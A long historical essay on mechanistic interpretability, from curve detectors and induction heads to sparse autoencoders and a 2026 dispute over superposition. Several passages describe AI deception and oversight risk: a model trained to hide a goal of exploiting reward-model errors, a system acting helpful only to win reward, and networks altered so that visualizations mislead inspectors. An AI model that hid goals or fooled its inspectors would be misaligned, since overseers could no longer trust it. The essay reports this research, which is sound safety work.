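The team chose to settle the question on a simple case. InceptionV1, a network from Google that sorts photographs into a thousand categories, has a family of neurons in one of its early layers that seem to detect curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, each at a different angle. Simple edge detectors surprised nobody, and detectors for whole objects met with much doubt. Curves lay in between. The essay lists seven arguments, the first four about what the neurons respond to and the rest about their connections:

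| What the researchers did | What they found |
|---|---|
| Generated images that excite the neuron | The images show curves |
| Searched for photographs that excite it | Curves at the expected angle, with weaker responses to imperfect ones |
| Drew artificial curves | The neuron responds only near its own angle, and not strongly to straight lines or sharp corners |
| Rotated the photographs | The response fades, and the next neuron in the family takes over |
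| Examined the weights leading in | They assemble a curve from lines and simpler curves |
| Examined the weights leading out | Later neurons use the curve to detect circles, spirals and rounded surfaces |
| Wrote the weights by hand | The imitation behaves much like the original |

The first four would be familiar to a neuroscientist, who also studies a cell by showing an animal different images. Research on circuits went further by examining the network's weights, which give a complete list of a neuron's connections. Neuroscientists rarely have such a list for a cell.

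A curve detector receives most of its input from simpler curve detectors in an earlier layer. It has a five-by-five grid of weights for each simpler detector, with one weight for each nearby position in the image. When the simpler detector has the same orientation, the large positive weights form a curve. The later detector therefore responds when there are small pieces of curve at every point where the larger curve should be. When the simpler detector has the opposite orientation, the weights along the curve are negative.

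An example with invented numbers shows why this works. Suppose the curve passes through five positions, and at each one the neuron gives a weight of 2 to detectors for pieces that bend the right way and −2 to detectors for pieces that bend the opposite way. A matching curve activates the first kind of detector at strength 1 in all five positions, for a total of 5 × 2 × 1 = 10. A curve that bends the opposite way gives −10, so the neuron doesn't respond, because these neurons output zero whenever their total is negative. A straight line might weakly activate both kinds of detector, at 0.3 each, which gives 3 − 3 = 0. Without the negative weights, the neuron would also respond to the line.

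The last argument in the table is the most demanding, because someone who had misunderstood a circuit could still produce attractive pictures of it but probably not weights that worked. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) reported building a small network by choosing its weights according to their explanation of the curve circuit instead of training it. Its curve neurons approximated those of InceptionV1 over a range of angles and radii. According to Olah, handwritten weights of this kind can even replace the part of the original network that they imitate.

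This shows that the explanation is enough to produce curve detection, but not whether InceptionV1 also uses the same neurons for something else. Olah and his colleagues acknowledged a long tail of small weights whose purpose they did not understand, and they could not rule out that something rare also excites the neurons. Their diagrams also merge two successive steps of the network into one and ignore an operation between them. They had written that the curve detectors they identified cover every angle, but Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, found additional ones that fill gaps between them. No single neuron corresponds to these additional detectors, which Gorton found with sparse autoencoders, a later technique for separating features that share neurons.

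People would also expect to find curves, which makes it easier to see them where there are none. The team's best answer to this worry was a type of neuron that nobody had predicted. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* describes fifteen neurons that respond when one side of an image patch has fine detail and the other side is smooth. These neurons puzzled the researchers at first, but the likely explanation is that a camera focused on an object blurs the background, so a change from sharp to smooth often marks the object's edge.

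### Dogs and cars

The circuits become more elaborate deeper in the network. Roughly a hundred of InceptionV1's categories are dog breeds, and the network has many neurons for dogs' heads. One set of neurons detects heads that face left and another detects heads that face right, and each set suppresses the other over several layers. Another neuron then combines the two sets and responds to a head facing either way. It would have been simpler to detect a jumble of eyes, fur and snout, and Olah was somewhat surprised that training could produce anything so orderly.

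The car detector receives input from neurons for windows, car bodies and wheels. The weights on these inputs depend on position, so windows strengthen its response near the top of the area it covers and wheels strengthen it near the bottom. The weights therefore contain a rough description of what a car looks like, which the network learned in training without anyone programming it in.

In the next layer, the network has no separate neuron for cars and instead spreads information about them over several neurons that mostly respond to dogs. The team called this superposition, and guessed that the network saves neurons by using the same ones for features that seldom occur together. Superposition became the centre of Olah's later research. Elsewhere in InceptionV1, one neuron responds to cats' faces, cats' legs and the fronts of cars. The images generated for it show whiskers and shiny bonnets,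 but nothing common to cats and cars.

Such polysemantic neurons were a serious problem for the claim that people can read circuits. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, one weight stands for 25 possible relationships, and nobody can tell from the weight alone which of them matter. The essay acknowledges this problem, but most of its examples, such as the curve detectors, come from the parts of InceptionV1 where it is mildest, so they make the network as a whole look easier to understand than it is.

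### Whether other networks are alike

Universality had the least support of the three claims. The team had seen curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in four different designs of image network, and in networks trained to recognise places instead of objects. They called this evidence anecdotal. Earlier studies had found neurons in different networks whose activations rise and fall together, but a fur detector and a dog detector would also do that, even though they detect different things. To show that two networks share a circuit, researchers would have to identify the same features over several layers in both and then compare the weights.

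Circuits research would still be possible without universality, but much less useful. If networks are alike, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of visual features and apply it to each new network. Otherwise they would have to study each network from scratch, and could do so only for a few of great importance to society.

By 2021 Olah was more confident, and told 80,000 Hours that different networks were "literally learning the same weights". Part of his evidence was CLIP, a model that OpenAI had trained to match images with captions. Its early layers looked much like those of other image networks, but its later layers contained a new kind of neuron, which Goh, Olah and others described that March. One responded to photographs of Spider-Man, drawings of him and his written name. Another responded to the colour yellow and to the words "yellow" and "lemon". Neuroscientists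 had found similar cells in people, including a famous one that responded to the actress Halle Berry.

The discovery also exposed a weakness. If the same neuron responds to an object and to its written name, a written name might fool the model. The researchers stuck a paper label saying "iPod" on an apple, and CLIP classified it as an iPod. This is a modest example of how the group hoped to find faults more generally, by understanding the mechanism and then confirming the fault by experiment.

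### Why Olah added the word "mechanistic"

When Olah started this research, interpretability of image networks mostly meant saliency maps. A saliency map shows which pixels of a particular photograph mattered most to the network's answer. In the simplest version, the importance of a pixel *x*ᵢ is

|∂*S*/∂*x*ᵢ|

where *S* is the network's score for the category it chose. This measures how much the score would change if the pixel changed slightly. If a network labels a photograph "ambulance" and the map lights up around the lettering on the side, the user learns that the lettering mattered. The map does not reveal whether the network responds to the word, to red shapes on white or to something else. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* had already described saliency maps as an impoverished way of looking into a network.

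In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested several methods for making saliency maps, which are meant to show which parts of an image influenced a network's output. They replaced the weights of trained networks with random numbers, which destroys whatever the networks have learned. The maps from some of the simpler methods changed, so those methods passed. Other methods produced much the same maps as before, so those maps could not have been explaining what the networks had learned. They looked convincing because they traced the outlines of objects in the photograph.

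*Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) quotes Olah's recollections of a walk he took with a senior colleague shortly before leaving Google. Saliency maps had put the colleague off so much that he told Olah "all interpretability is bullshit". Olah wanted a name that would persuade such people to take a second look. "Mechanistic" signalled that he aimed to explain how a network's weights carry out an algorithm. The term suited the OpenAI team's work, although other researchers have since stretched it to cover almost any study of a model's insides.

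Other researchers also examined individual neurons. In 2017 David Bau and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had published Network Dissection, which did so automatically. They used thousands of images in which people had outlined and labelled objects, parts, materials and colours, and checked whether the region that activated a neuron matched one of the outlines. Every neuron was scored by a fixed rule, which left less room for wishful thinking than judging images by eye. They also found that single neurons matched human concepts more often than random combinations of neurons did, which supports the decision to study neurons one at a time. But the method could find only concepts that somebody had labelled in advance, so it would have missed the high-low frequency detectors, and it did not explain how the network's computations work.

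### Can the pictures be trusted?

Feature visualization was open to the same suspicion as saliency maps, since it also produces striking images that people then interpret. Roland Zimmermann and colleagues tested whether the images help people predict what a neuron will do. They showed volunteers the images generated for a neuron, then two copies of a new photograph with different patches covered, and asked which copy would excite the neuron more. Volunteers did somewhat better with the generated images than without any help, but no better than those who had seen ordinary photographs that excite the neuron.

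Robert Geirhos and colleagues showed that feature visualizations can be faked. They altered networks so that the method produced whatever picture they chose, while the networks classified ordinary photographs just as before. This is possible because generated images look so different from photographs that a network can process the two along different paths. They also found signs that unaltered networks use different paths to some extent.

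These results do little to weaken the case for curve detectors, which also rests on artificial drawings, rotated photographs and handwritten weights that worked. They matter more for the deeper layers. In the 2020 essay, the team had written of a dog detector that generated images and photographs together were "already quite a strong argument", and for most neurons they had little other evidence. The experiment on fakes is also a problem for using the method for safety. Geirhos and his colleagues tampered with their networks on purpose, and a safety inspector would need a method that still works after such tampering, or when training has produced the same effect by accident.

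### Why this was supposed to help with safety

"Zoom In" makes its case almost entirely in scientific terms. It takes as its models Robert Hooke, who drew cells seen through a microscope, and the biologists who followed him. It argues that claims about circuits can be proved wrong, because someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will happen when a weight changes. That appealed to people in the safety community who thought machine learning had too few claims that could be tested. In a LessWrong post, the safety researcher Evan Hubinger welcomed the paper as a step towards Olah's idea of machine learning as a natural science, in which people could build a field on testable claims.

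In the 2021 interviews, Olah explained how concerns about safety motivated his work on interpretability. He had no firm theory of how AI would go wrong and distrusted attempts to work it out in advance, because his own had often been mistaken. Developers could test a system for the problems they had thought of, but he worried about the ones they had not, and interpretability was an attempt to make those visible. A system might also do the right thing for the wrong reason, such as behaving helpfully only to obtain a reward from the people watching, which is the difficulty behind Bostrom's treacherous turn.

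He described several degrees of success. At best, people would understand a powerful system completely and know that it was not lying to them. Failing that, they might understand one part well enough to tell whether the system was manipulating someone. At the least, they might catch some problems some of the time, which would give developers a chance to start again and give society a better idea of how common such problems are. The weaker versions are easier to defend because they do not require anyone to understand a whole network, but a method that catches only some problems may falsely reassure people.

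Beyond preventing harm, he hoped that people might learn from networks as they do from a microscope, and understand the world better themselves instead of handing decisions to machines they could not follow. He admitted that such a "microscope AI" would be harder to achieve than the alternatives and probably less competitive.

Olah agreed that the main drawback of the approach was the difficulty of scaling it to large networks. The largest circuit his group had carefully understood contained about 50,000 weights, and GPT-3 had 3.5 million times as many. He hoped that recurring patterns would reduce the work, as they had with curves, where researchers who understood the circuit for one angle could rotate it to understand the rest. Researchers might also find larger structures in a network, as anatomists study organs without tracing every cell. If the stakes were high enough, society might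 pay many people to inspect a network by hand.

By 2021 the group had made useful discoveries about ordinary faults, such as a model that pictured barbells with arms attached and another that mistook an apple labelled "iPod" for an iPod, but it had not found a hidden goal or deception in any system. Image classifiers were unlikely to contain either, since they only name what is in a picture. Amodei, who is not an impartial judge, later credited Olah with one of the first truly systematic attempts to open the black box. Olah left OpenAI in December 2020 and soon joined Amodei and other former colleagues in starting Anthropic, where he turned to language models.

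## Understanding language models: the Transformer Circuits work from 2021

Olah turned to language models because Anthropic was building them. Its other founders had also left OpenAI. They included Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela; Tom Brown, lead author of the GPT-3 paper; Jack Clark, who had run OpenAI's policy work; and the physicists Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, who had measured how steadily language models improve with size. Dario Amodei has since said that they left because they had their own idea of how to build powerful AI carefully, and that it is unproductive to keep arguing with someone else's vision. He denied the common story that they left over OpenAI's 2019 deal with Microsoft.

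In May 2021 Anthropic announced that it had raised $124 million in a round led by Jaan Tallinn, who had given money to the Singularity Institute a decade earlier. The founders argued that researchers can study the dangers of the most capable models only if they have those models. People who had complained in 2017 that OpenAI made humanity less safe could say the same about Anthropic, and Anthropic's later success as a competitor strengthened their case.

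Olah's first colleagues on interpretability there included Nelson Elhage, Catherine Olsson, Neel Nanda and Tom Henighan. They published their work as a series of web articles, the Transformer Circuits Thread, in the style of Distill. Much of what Olah had learned from InceptionV1 did not carry over to language models. Feature visualization adjusts an image a little at a time, but words are discrete and can't be changed gradually. Transformers, the networks behind modern language models, also have attention heads, which image networks like InceptionV1 lack.

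### A shared channel

A transformer divides a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a list of numbers for each one. The list starts as a code for the token. In every layer, attention heads and neurons compute something from the list and add the result to it. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's list into a probability for each possible next token.

In Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), the team called this running total the residual stream and treated it as a channel through which the parts of the model communicate:

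final list = code for the token + everything the heads added + everything the neurons added

A head in any later layer, whether the second or the fortieth, can read what a head in the first layer wrote, unless another component has since cancelled it. Because the contributions add up (apart from a rescaling step), researchers can follow one route from an input token to the prediction and ignore the others.

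An attention head moves information from one token's list to another's. What a head adds at position *i* is

output(*i*) = Σ α(*i*, *j*) × *M* × *x*(*j*)

where *x*(*j*) is the list at an earlier position *j*, α(*i*, *j*) is the share of attention that position *i* gives to position *j*, and *M* is a fixed table of weights. The shares add up to 1. One set of weights determines α, which is where the head gets its information, and another set determines *M*, which is what it does with the information once it has it. The team found that they could study the two almost separately, and read from *M* which predictions a head would favour after attending to any given token.

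"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" begins with the simplest transformers that could be trained, which had attention heads but no neurons. With no layers, such a model can only learn which token tends to follow which. With one layer, it can also use a single earlier token, so an earlier "keep" can make "mind" more likely after "in" and "bay" more likely after "at". Because α and *M* are separate, a head that learns both phrases should also make a particular mistake. The current word, "in" or "at", determines how much attention "keep" receives, but what the head copies depends only on "keep". The head must therefore also make "keep in bay" and "keep at mind" more likely. The paper reports errors of this kind in the weights. They are good evidence that its account of the head is right, since nobody would have guessed them from the model's fluent output.

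### Induction heads

In a two-layer model, heads in the second layer can use the output of heads in the first. A course chapter from David Bau's lab at Northeastern University credits Olah with first noticing the most important result of this, which he and his colleagues named the induction head. An induction head completes the pattern "A B … A" with "B".

Suppose a story introduces a character called Mabel Orrick, and "Mabel" appears again a page later. For simplicity, each name is one token here.

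1. In the first layer, one head always attends to the token just before. At "Orrick" it adds a note to the residual stream that the preceding token was "Mabel".
2. In the second layer, at the second "Mabel", the induction head attends to any position with a note that the preceding token was "Mabel". It finds "Orrick".
3. The head copies "Orrick" into the stream at the current position, which raises the probability that "Orrick" comes next.

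The model turns matching scores into shares of attention by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. If the text is "A B C D A", and the score for B is 5 and for the other four positions 0, then B receives

exp(5) / (exp(5) + 4) = 148.4 / 152.4 = 0.97

or 97 per cent of the attention. A one-layer model of this kind cannot do this, because at "Orrick" it has no record of what came before. The rule also has nothing to do with what the words mean. The team tested it on random tokens repeated in the same order, which no model could have memorised, and the heads still found the right place.

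### Learning from context

Language models improve at predicting a text as they read further into it. They pick up names, style and subject, and can learn a task from a few examples in a prompt, without any change to their weights. This is called in-context learning, and it was much of what made GPT-3 surprising. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) proposed that induction heads might be responsible for most in-context learning in transformers of every size. The paper has 26 authors, including Amodei and most of Anthropic's other founders.

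"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" measured in-context learning by comparing the loss at the 500th token of a text with the loss at the 50th. Early in training, this difference grew abruptly from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 in models with two or more layers. A difference of 0.4 means that the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability late in the text as it does early on, since exp(0.4) is 1.49. Induction heads formed during the same short period. One-layer models, which cannot form them, showed no such change.

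Something else might have developed in the same period and caused the improvement, so the team changed the architecture to give each position some information about the preceding token automatically. With this change, an induction head needs only one layer. One-layer models now went through the abrupt change too, and two-layer models went through it earlier. In small models, the team also switched off heads one at a time after training. Removing induction heads badly damaged in-context learning, while removing most other heads did not.

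These interventions provide causal evidence, which is strong for small models without neurons. For models with up to 13 billion weights, Olsson and colleagues had mainly the timing, which they described as correlational evidence. They also gave examples of heads in larger models that do something less literal than copying, such as attending to the matching word in an English sentence while the model writes the French translation. These examples make it plausible that one mechanism develops into a more general one, but a few selected heads cannot show how much of the model's ability depends on such heads.

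Later work supports a more limited claim about induction heads. In 2025 Kayo Yin and Jacob Steinhardt compared them with heads that carry a summary of the task the examples illustrate. In most models they studied, especially the larger ones, removing these task-summary heads hurt learning from examples more than removing induction heads did. But many of the task-summary heads had started as induction heads earlier in training. The 2022 measure counts any improvement in prediction over a long text. Most of that improvement may come from repeated names and phrases, so it may have a different cause from learning a new task. *What Needs to Go Right for an Induction Head?* also noted that researchers still had to explain why a model develops several induction heads and why they appear so suddenly.

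### More features than neurons

The induction head is the best-understood circuit in language models partly because it needs no neurons. The layers of neurons hold about two thirds of the weights in ordinary transformers, and they were hard to interpret with the method that had worked for curves. One neuron in a small Anthropic model responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, requests to web servers and Korean text. In 2022 the team changed the formula for the neurons' output to discourage such mixtures. People could then interpret more of the neurons, but there were signs that the change had made some of the model's other features harder to see.

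The favoured explanation was superposition, which Olah's group had proposed for the car and dog neurons in InceptionV1. *Toy Models of Superposition*, which Elhage, Olah and others published in September 2022, showed that a network can store more features than it has dimensions, and when doing so improves its performance.

In the smallest case there are two features and only one number to store them in. Let *x*₁ and *x*₂ be the strengths of the features. The network stores the difference,

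*h* = *x*₁ − *x*₂

and then recovers each feature by reading positive values of *h* as the first and negative values as the second. If *x*₁ is 0.8 and *x*₂ is absent, *h* is 0.8 and the network recovers both correctly. If only *x*₂ is present, at 0.6, then *h* is −0.6 and it is right again. The trouble comes when both are present. Then *h* is 0.2, and the network concludes that the first feature is weak and the second absent.

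The alternative is to store the first feature exactly and always guess the average value of the second. To compare the two, suppose that each feature is present independently with the same probability, at a random strength between 0 and 1. The average squared errors, added over both features, are:

| How often each feature is present | Store one and guess the other | Store both in one number |
|---|---|---|
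| 10 per cent of the time | 0.031 | 0.003 |
| 50 per cent | 0.104 | 0.083 |
| Always | 0.083 | 0.333 |

Sharing is ten times better when the features are rare and four times worse when both are always present. On these assumptions, the two methods break even when each feature is present about 57 per cent of the time. Most of the things a language model might need to recognise, such as Korean text or a particular footballer, are absent from nearly every sentence, which suggests that it should share a great deal. When the team trained networks without choosing a method for them, the networks moved to sharing once features became rare enough. With two numbers and five features, the network arranged the features like the corners of a pentagon. Large networks have much more room to share, because a list of a thousand numbers has only a thousand perpendicular directions but vastly more that are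 nearly perpendicular.

Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, which explained superposition to a general audience, sums it up as "Inside every AI is a bigger AI, trying to get out". The toy models suggest that this is true of real models but could not establish it, because they only had to store and recover numbers, and the researchers had chosen the features in advance. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains that superposition is one hypothesis for why researchers observe polysemantic neurons. Such a neuron might instead respond to a single concept that nobody has recognised. The distinction between the observation and the hypothesis received little attention until 2026.

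### How a sparse autoencoder works

If features overlap, researchers need some way to separate them without knowing what they are. A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that tries to do this. It takes the activations from one layer of a language model, converts them into a much longer list of candidate features, and then tries to rebuild the original activations from that list. Training minimises

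loss = (reconstruction error)² + λ × (sum of the feature activations)

The second term penalizes the use of features, so the autoencoder learns to describe each set of activations with as few of them as possible. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose two neurons often fire together at a strength of 3 each. An autoencoder with one feature per neuron would reconstruct this by activating both features at 3, for a total of 6. A single feature that points diagonally between the two neurons could do the same with an activation of 4.24, the length of the diagonal. Both reconstructions are perfect, but training penalises total activation, so it favours the diagonal feature. This helps if the model uses the combination to represent one concept. But if the neurons represent "red" and "triangle", and the training texts happen to mention many red triangles, training also favours a "red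 triangle" feature, even though the model represents the two concepts separately.

In October 2023 Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity*, a study of a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. The team trained its main autoencoder, which had 4,096 features, or eight for every neuron, on eight billion sets of activations. These included features for Arabic script, DNA sequences and Hebrew text, none of which was apparent from any single neuron. A member of the team rated how interpretable neurons and features were on a scale up to 14, without knowing which was which. The median neuron scored 0, meaning that the rater could not form any hypothesis about it, and the median feature scored 12. When the team forced a feature to be active, the model wrote the corresponding kind of text.

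The reconstruction was incomplete. When the autoencoder's output replaced the real activations, the model kept 79 per cent of the improvement in prediction that its neurons provided. A single feature in a small autoencoder often split into several in a larger one, and this splitting had no obvious end point, so there was no one correct number of features.

A group with far less money had reached similar conclusions about three weeks earlier. Hoagy Cunningham, Lee Sharkey and three colleagues used two small public models, with 70 million and 410 million weights, and studied the residual stream instead of the neurons. They had no team of raters, so they relied on an automated method from OpenAI. In this method, a language model is given examples of what activates a feature, writes an explanation, and then predicts the feature's activations on new text from the explanation alone. Their features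 scored better than directions found by standard statistical methods. Two groups had now found the method for finding features useful on different models and in different parts of them, which made it less likely that either had been lucky.

### From 512 neurons to commercial models

In May 2024 Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its commercial models, using an autoencoder with 34 million features. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in photographs, much like CLIP's Spider-Man neuron. When researchers kept this feature strongly active, the model's responses identified it as the bridge. They also found features related to deception, flattery and faults in computer code, but warned that a feature for lying might respond to stories about lies without indicating whether the model itself was lying.

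The method still lost a lot of information. OpenAI trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4 that year, and found that running the model on the reconstructed activations reduced its performance to about that of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. Olah had raised the possibility that much of a network is "effectively unobservable dark matter", as quoted in Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*.

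In March 2025 Anthropic tried to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku gets from a question to an answer, which a list of features does not explain. Researchers replaced the model's neurons with a network of more readable features and drew diagrams of which features influenced which. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated features for Texas, which in turn activated features for Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the answer changed to Sacramento. They also found that when the model wrote rhyming verse, it often settled on the rhyme before writing the line. But the diagrams gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and each diagram described the replacement network, which might reach the same answer as the original model in a different way.

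### The case against sparse autoencoders

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported disappointing results from using autoencoder features to detect harmful requests to a chatbot, including disguised requests of kinds that had not appeared in training. The team mainly compared detectors built from a small number of these features with a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the model's activations fitted to labelled examples. A probe takes a few minutes to make but explains nothing about the model. The probe was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar requests, where the feature-based detectors did clearly worse. Probes trained on the autoencoder's reconstructions also did worse than probes trained on the original activations, so the autoencoder had evidently lost information that mattered. The team then gave autoencoders lower priority.

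This result comes from one task, and the labelled examples gave the probe an advantage. Training a probe also requires knowing what to look for, while Olah had hoped that interpretability would reveal problems nobody had thought of. But if the features were the model's real units of thought, a detector built from them should have worked at least as well as the probe on unfamiliar requests.

Steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by altering its activations, gave a similar result. In *AxBench*, a Stanford group found that simple methods, including asking the model in the prompt, worked better than autoencoders. *Steering LLMs? Actually, Sparse Autoencoders Can Outperform Simple Baselines* was written in reply. In *Methodological disaster zone* (2026), Christopher Potts, who supervised some of the Stanford group, recounts that one of them asked online whether anyone had ever written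 a "diss track" about a person's paper, and Potts responded with a song that insults both sides.

A version of the test that some saliency maps had failed in 2018 was perhaps more damaging. Researchers trained autoencoders on transformers with random weights, which had learned nothing. On the usual overall measures, the features often looked about as interpretable as those from trained models. Some features of trained models were clearly more complex, but researchers could not rely on the standard scores to identify them. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes the mood by then as "confused and miserable". Different teams had mapped the same model and found different features, and a feature that seemed to mean "God" might respond to any awe-inspiring text, or to text with no logical connection.

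Chughtai, Batson and colleagues (2025), from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, several universities and smaller organisations, described these difficulties in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They discussed the errors and the cost, and also questioned the assumption that a model represents every feature as a direction. If some features have another form, a better autoencoder will not find them.

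### Amodei's deadline

A month after DeepMind's report, Amodei published the essay "The Urgency of Interpretability". He wrote that people are right to be alarmed that developers do not understand their own systems, and that no earlier technology had been like this. He wanted AI models to have routine examinations, similar to medical scans, that would look for tendencies to lie or seek power. He said Anthropic aimed for interpretability that could "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He thought AI systems equal to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive in 2026 or 2027, possibly before interpretability was ready. He asked other companies to put more people on the problem and governments to require openness about safety practices. He also supported limits on chip exports to China, partly to gain time.

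His best evidence was an exercise that Anthropic had run that spring. One group trained a model to have a hidden objective, which was to exploit the known errors of the reward models used in RLHF, and four other teams had to discover it. Three succeeded, some with the help of a sparse autoencoder. The team that failed could only talk to the model. Olah's methods had never found this kind of hidden goal in an image network. But Anthropic had planted the goal, the teams knew there was something to find, and the successful teams could also search the training data and question the model. The exercise does not show how much the autoencoder helped, or what it would find in a model whose hidden goal had arisen by accident.

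Anthropic has also continued to look for larger structures. Wes Gurnee and colleagues there have taken up the "global workspace", an idea from psychology that a thought becomes conscious when many separate brain processes can use it. Mint's *The search for consciousness inside LLMs* describes an experiment in which researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and to "introspect deeply" while counting. The model's reply was an ordinary count, so the researchers could tell only from its activations whether the second instruction had made any difference.

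### Cammarata's reversal

On 15 October 2026 Nick Cammarata, one of Olah's original collaborators, argued that the whole effort to separate overlapping features had started from a mistake. Cammarata had traced the curve circuits at OpenAI and co-written "Zoom In". He now works at Goodfire, an interpretability start-up that investors valued at $1.25 billion in February. He made the argument in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, a 26,000-word essay that he labels a working hypothesis. He claims that most neurons have one understandable job, and that superposition was the wrong explanation for the ones that seemed not to.

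He went back to the InceptionV1 neuron that responds to cats' faces and the fronts of cars. He had seen its images hundreds of times without stopping to consider what they might have in common. He now thinks the neuron detects a V shape. It also responds to foxes, pointed flames and the corner of a pool table, and round shapes suppress it. The suppression is better evidence than the list of pointed objects, because people can find a common shape in almost any set of photographs. Cats' legs, which the 2020 essay also mentioned, fit the explanation less obviously. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that he revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron does still detect cats and cars, and that the V is their shared feature.

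The other famous example was the car detector whose information seemed to spread into dog neurons. Cammarata and Olah had thought that the network stored information about the car there for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now says that no later neuron uses that combination of dog neurons. He found over a hundred neurons that detect a pose which dogs, cars and other objects can share, so a "dog" neuron may respond to a car because of its pose. He also says that he never saw another circuit of this kind and that, to his knowledge, nobody has published one.

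His most informative experiment was to retrain the network. In the original InceptionV1, he could interpret almost none of the neurons in the last layer. He kept the size and training data the same but added design improvements that engineers have since adopted to help deep layers learn, and then found 99 to 100 per cent of the last-layer neurons easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smallest networks covered broad categories, such as a single neuron for all kinds of car, while larger networks had separate neurons for different kinds. This suggests that lack of room does not explain why neurons combine unrelated features, since the smallest networks would then have combined them most.

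For language models, he relies on a process he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron acquires new uses, each related to an earlier one. One neuron started by detecting the letters "iy", came to detect "diy", and eventually responded to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". To someone who saw the neuron only at the end of training, it would seem to have two unrelated uses. Another neuron responded to "pr", to strings of scrambled characters in web addresses, and to some Bengali. The strings and the Bengali, once decoded and translated, also turned out to be words with "pr".

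In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a public Chinese model, he counted the positive and negative sides of each neuron separately as "poles". He estimates that about 90 per cent of these poles have one main job and 7 per cent have two related jobs. He does not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 per cent. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* also gives a figure for GPT-2 XL, an older model. His 2023 project at OpenAI could interpret only 1.7 per cent of that model's 307,200 neurons.

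| Network | Year of study | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's one-layer model | 2023 | Median neuron scored 0 out of 14 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2023 | 1.7 per cent interpretable |
| GPT-2 XL, random sample of 500 | 2026 | About 70 per cent have one main meaning |
| Qwen3-32B | 2026 | About 90 per cent of poles have one main job |

The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the work is important but warns that the rise from 1.7 to 90 per cent does not compare like with like. The two GPT-2 XL figures are a fairer comparison because they concern the same network. With a sample of 500, the 70 per cent figure has a margin of error of only about four points. Much of the uncertainty is about what counts as one meaning. Cammarata admits that his percentages depend on how many of a neuron's weak activations he includes, and on whether, for example, closely related idioms in two languages count as one meaning.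 The modern AI tools that helped him are also good at suggesting connections, so they are more likely to find a real common theme but also more likely to produce a false one.

Neel Nanda, who had moved from Anthropic to lead interpretability at Google DeepMind, pressed this objection. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* quotes him as calling the essay "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks the essay defines a neuron with a single meaning too loosely, and that several of its examples still have more than one meaning. He also doubts that describing each neuron well would guarantee a complete picture, since a neuron for pointed objects and a neuron for socks could together contribute to something dangerous. Cammarata replies, in effect, that each explained neuron limits what its neighbours can be doing,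 as in a crossword, so understanding the whole network may be easier than searching it for deception.

According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, Potts considers the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, which works on alignment theory, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of the best models. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon predicted that people might remember the essay as "a major moment in scientific history". OpenAI may have had a commercial interest in the matter. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that the company had been discussing acquiring Goodfire or partnering with it, and that Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

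Cammarata has made a good case that the field based too much on two examples from one image network, but he has not shown that superposition is rare everywhere. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* used autoencoders to find curve detectors that no single neuron accounts for, although a defender of his view could say that these are just blends of neighbouring neurons. The residual stream is a bigger problem for his view. In GPT-2 XL, it has 1,600 numbers at each position, and the model has to distinguish about 50,000 tokens in it, so their codes must overlap even if every neuron that reads them has a single function. Goodfire has promised a technical paper with fuller results for models of up to trillions of weights, including Kimi K3.

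## How mechanistic interpretability became a community of its own

In 2021 Olah's group at Anthropic was almost alone in tracing circuits through language models. When Cammarata published his essay five years later, students and independent researchers could test claims like his on public models with free software. Neel Nanda did much to bring this about by writing tools and guides for beginners and suggesting problems for them to try. After leaving Anthropic, he worked independently for a time before joining Google DeepMind.

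### Software, guides and mentors

At Anthropic, Elhage and Olah had built Garcon, a program for examining the insides of models. In August 2022 Nanda started a free library with a similar design, which became TransformerLens. In TransformerLens, one line of code loads GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model that anyone can download, and another runs it on a text and records its activations. Others have since maintained the library, most recently Bryce Meyer and Jonah Larson.

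With such a library, a beginner could try activation patching, one of the field's standard experiments. Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher runs the second sentence again, but replaces the output of one attention head with its output from the first sentence. If the model now predicts "Paris", that head carries information about which landmark the sentence mentions. Repeating this for every head shows which heads carry this information.

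Nanda also wrote a guide to getting started and, around the end of 2022, a series of posts called *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. The problems covered very small language models, circuits in ordinary ones, networks that do arithmetic, and superposition. One reader put them in a spreadsheet so that people could find collaborators and avoid duplicating work. Nanda also promoted the list in a talk to effective altruists. By July 2024 he no longer recommended the list, because it did not mention sparse autoencoders.

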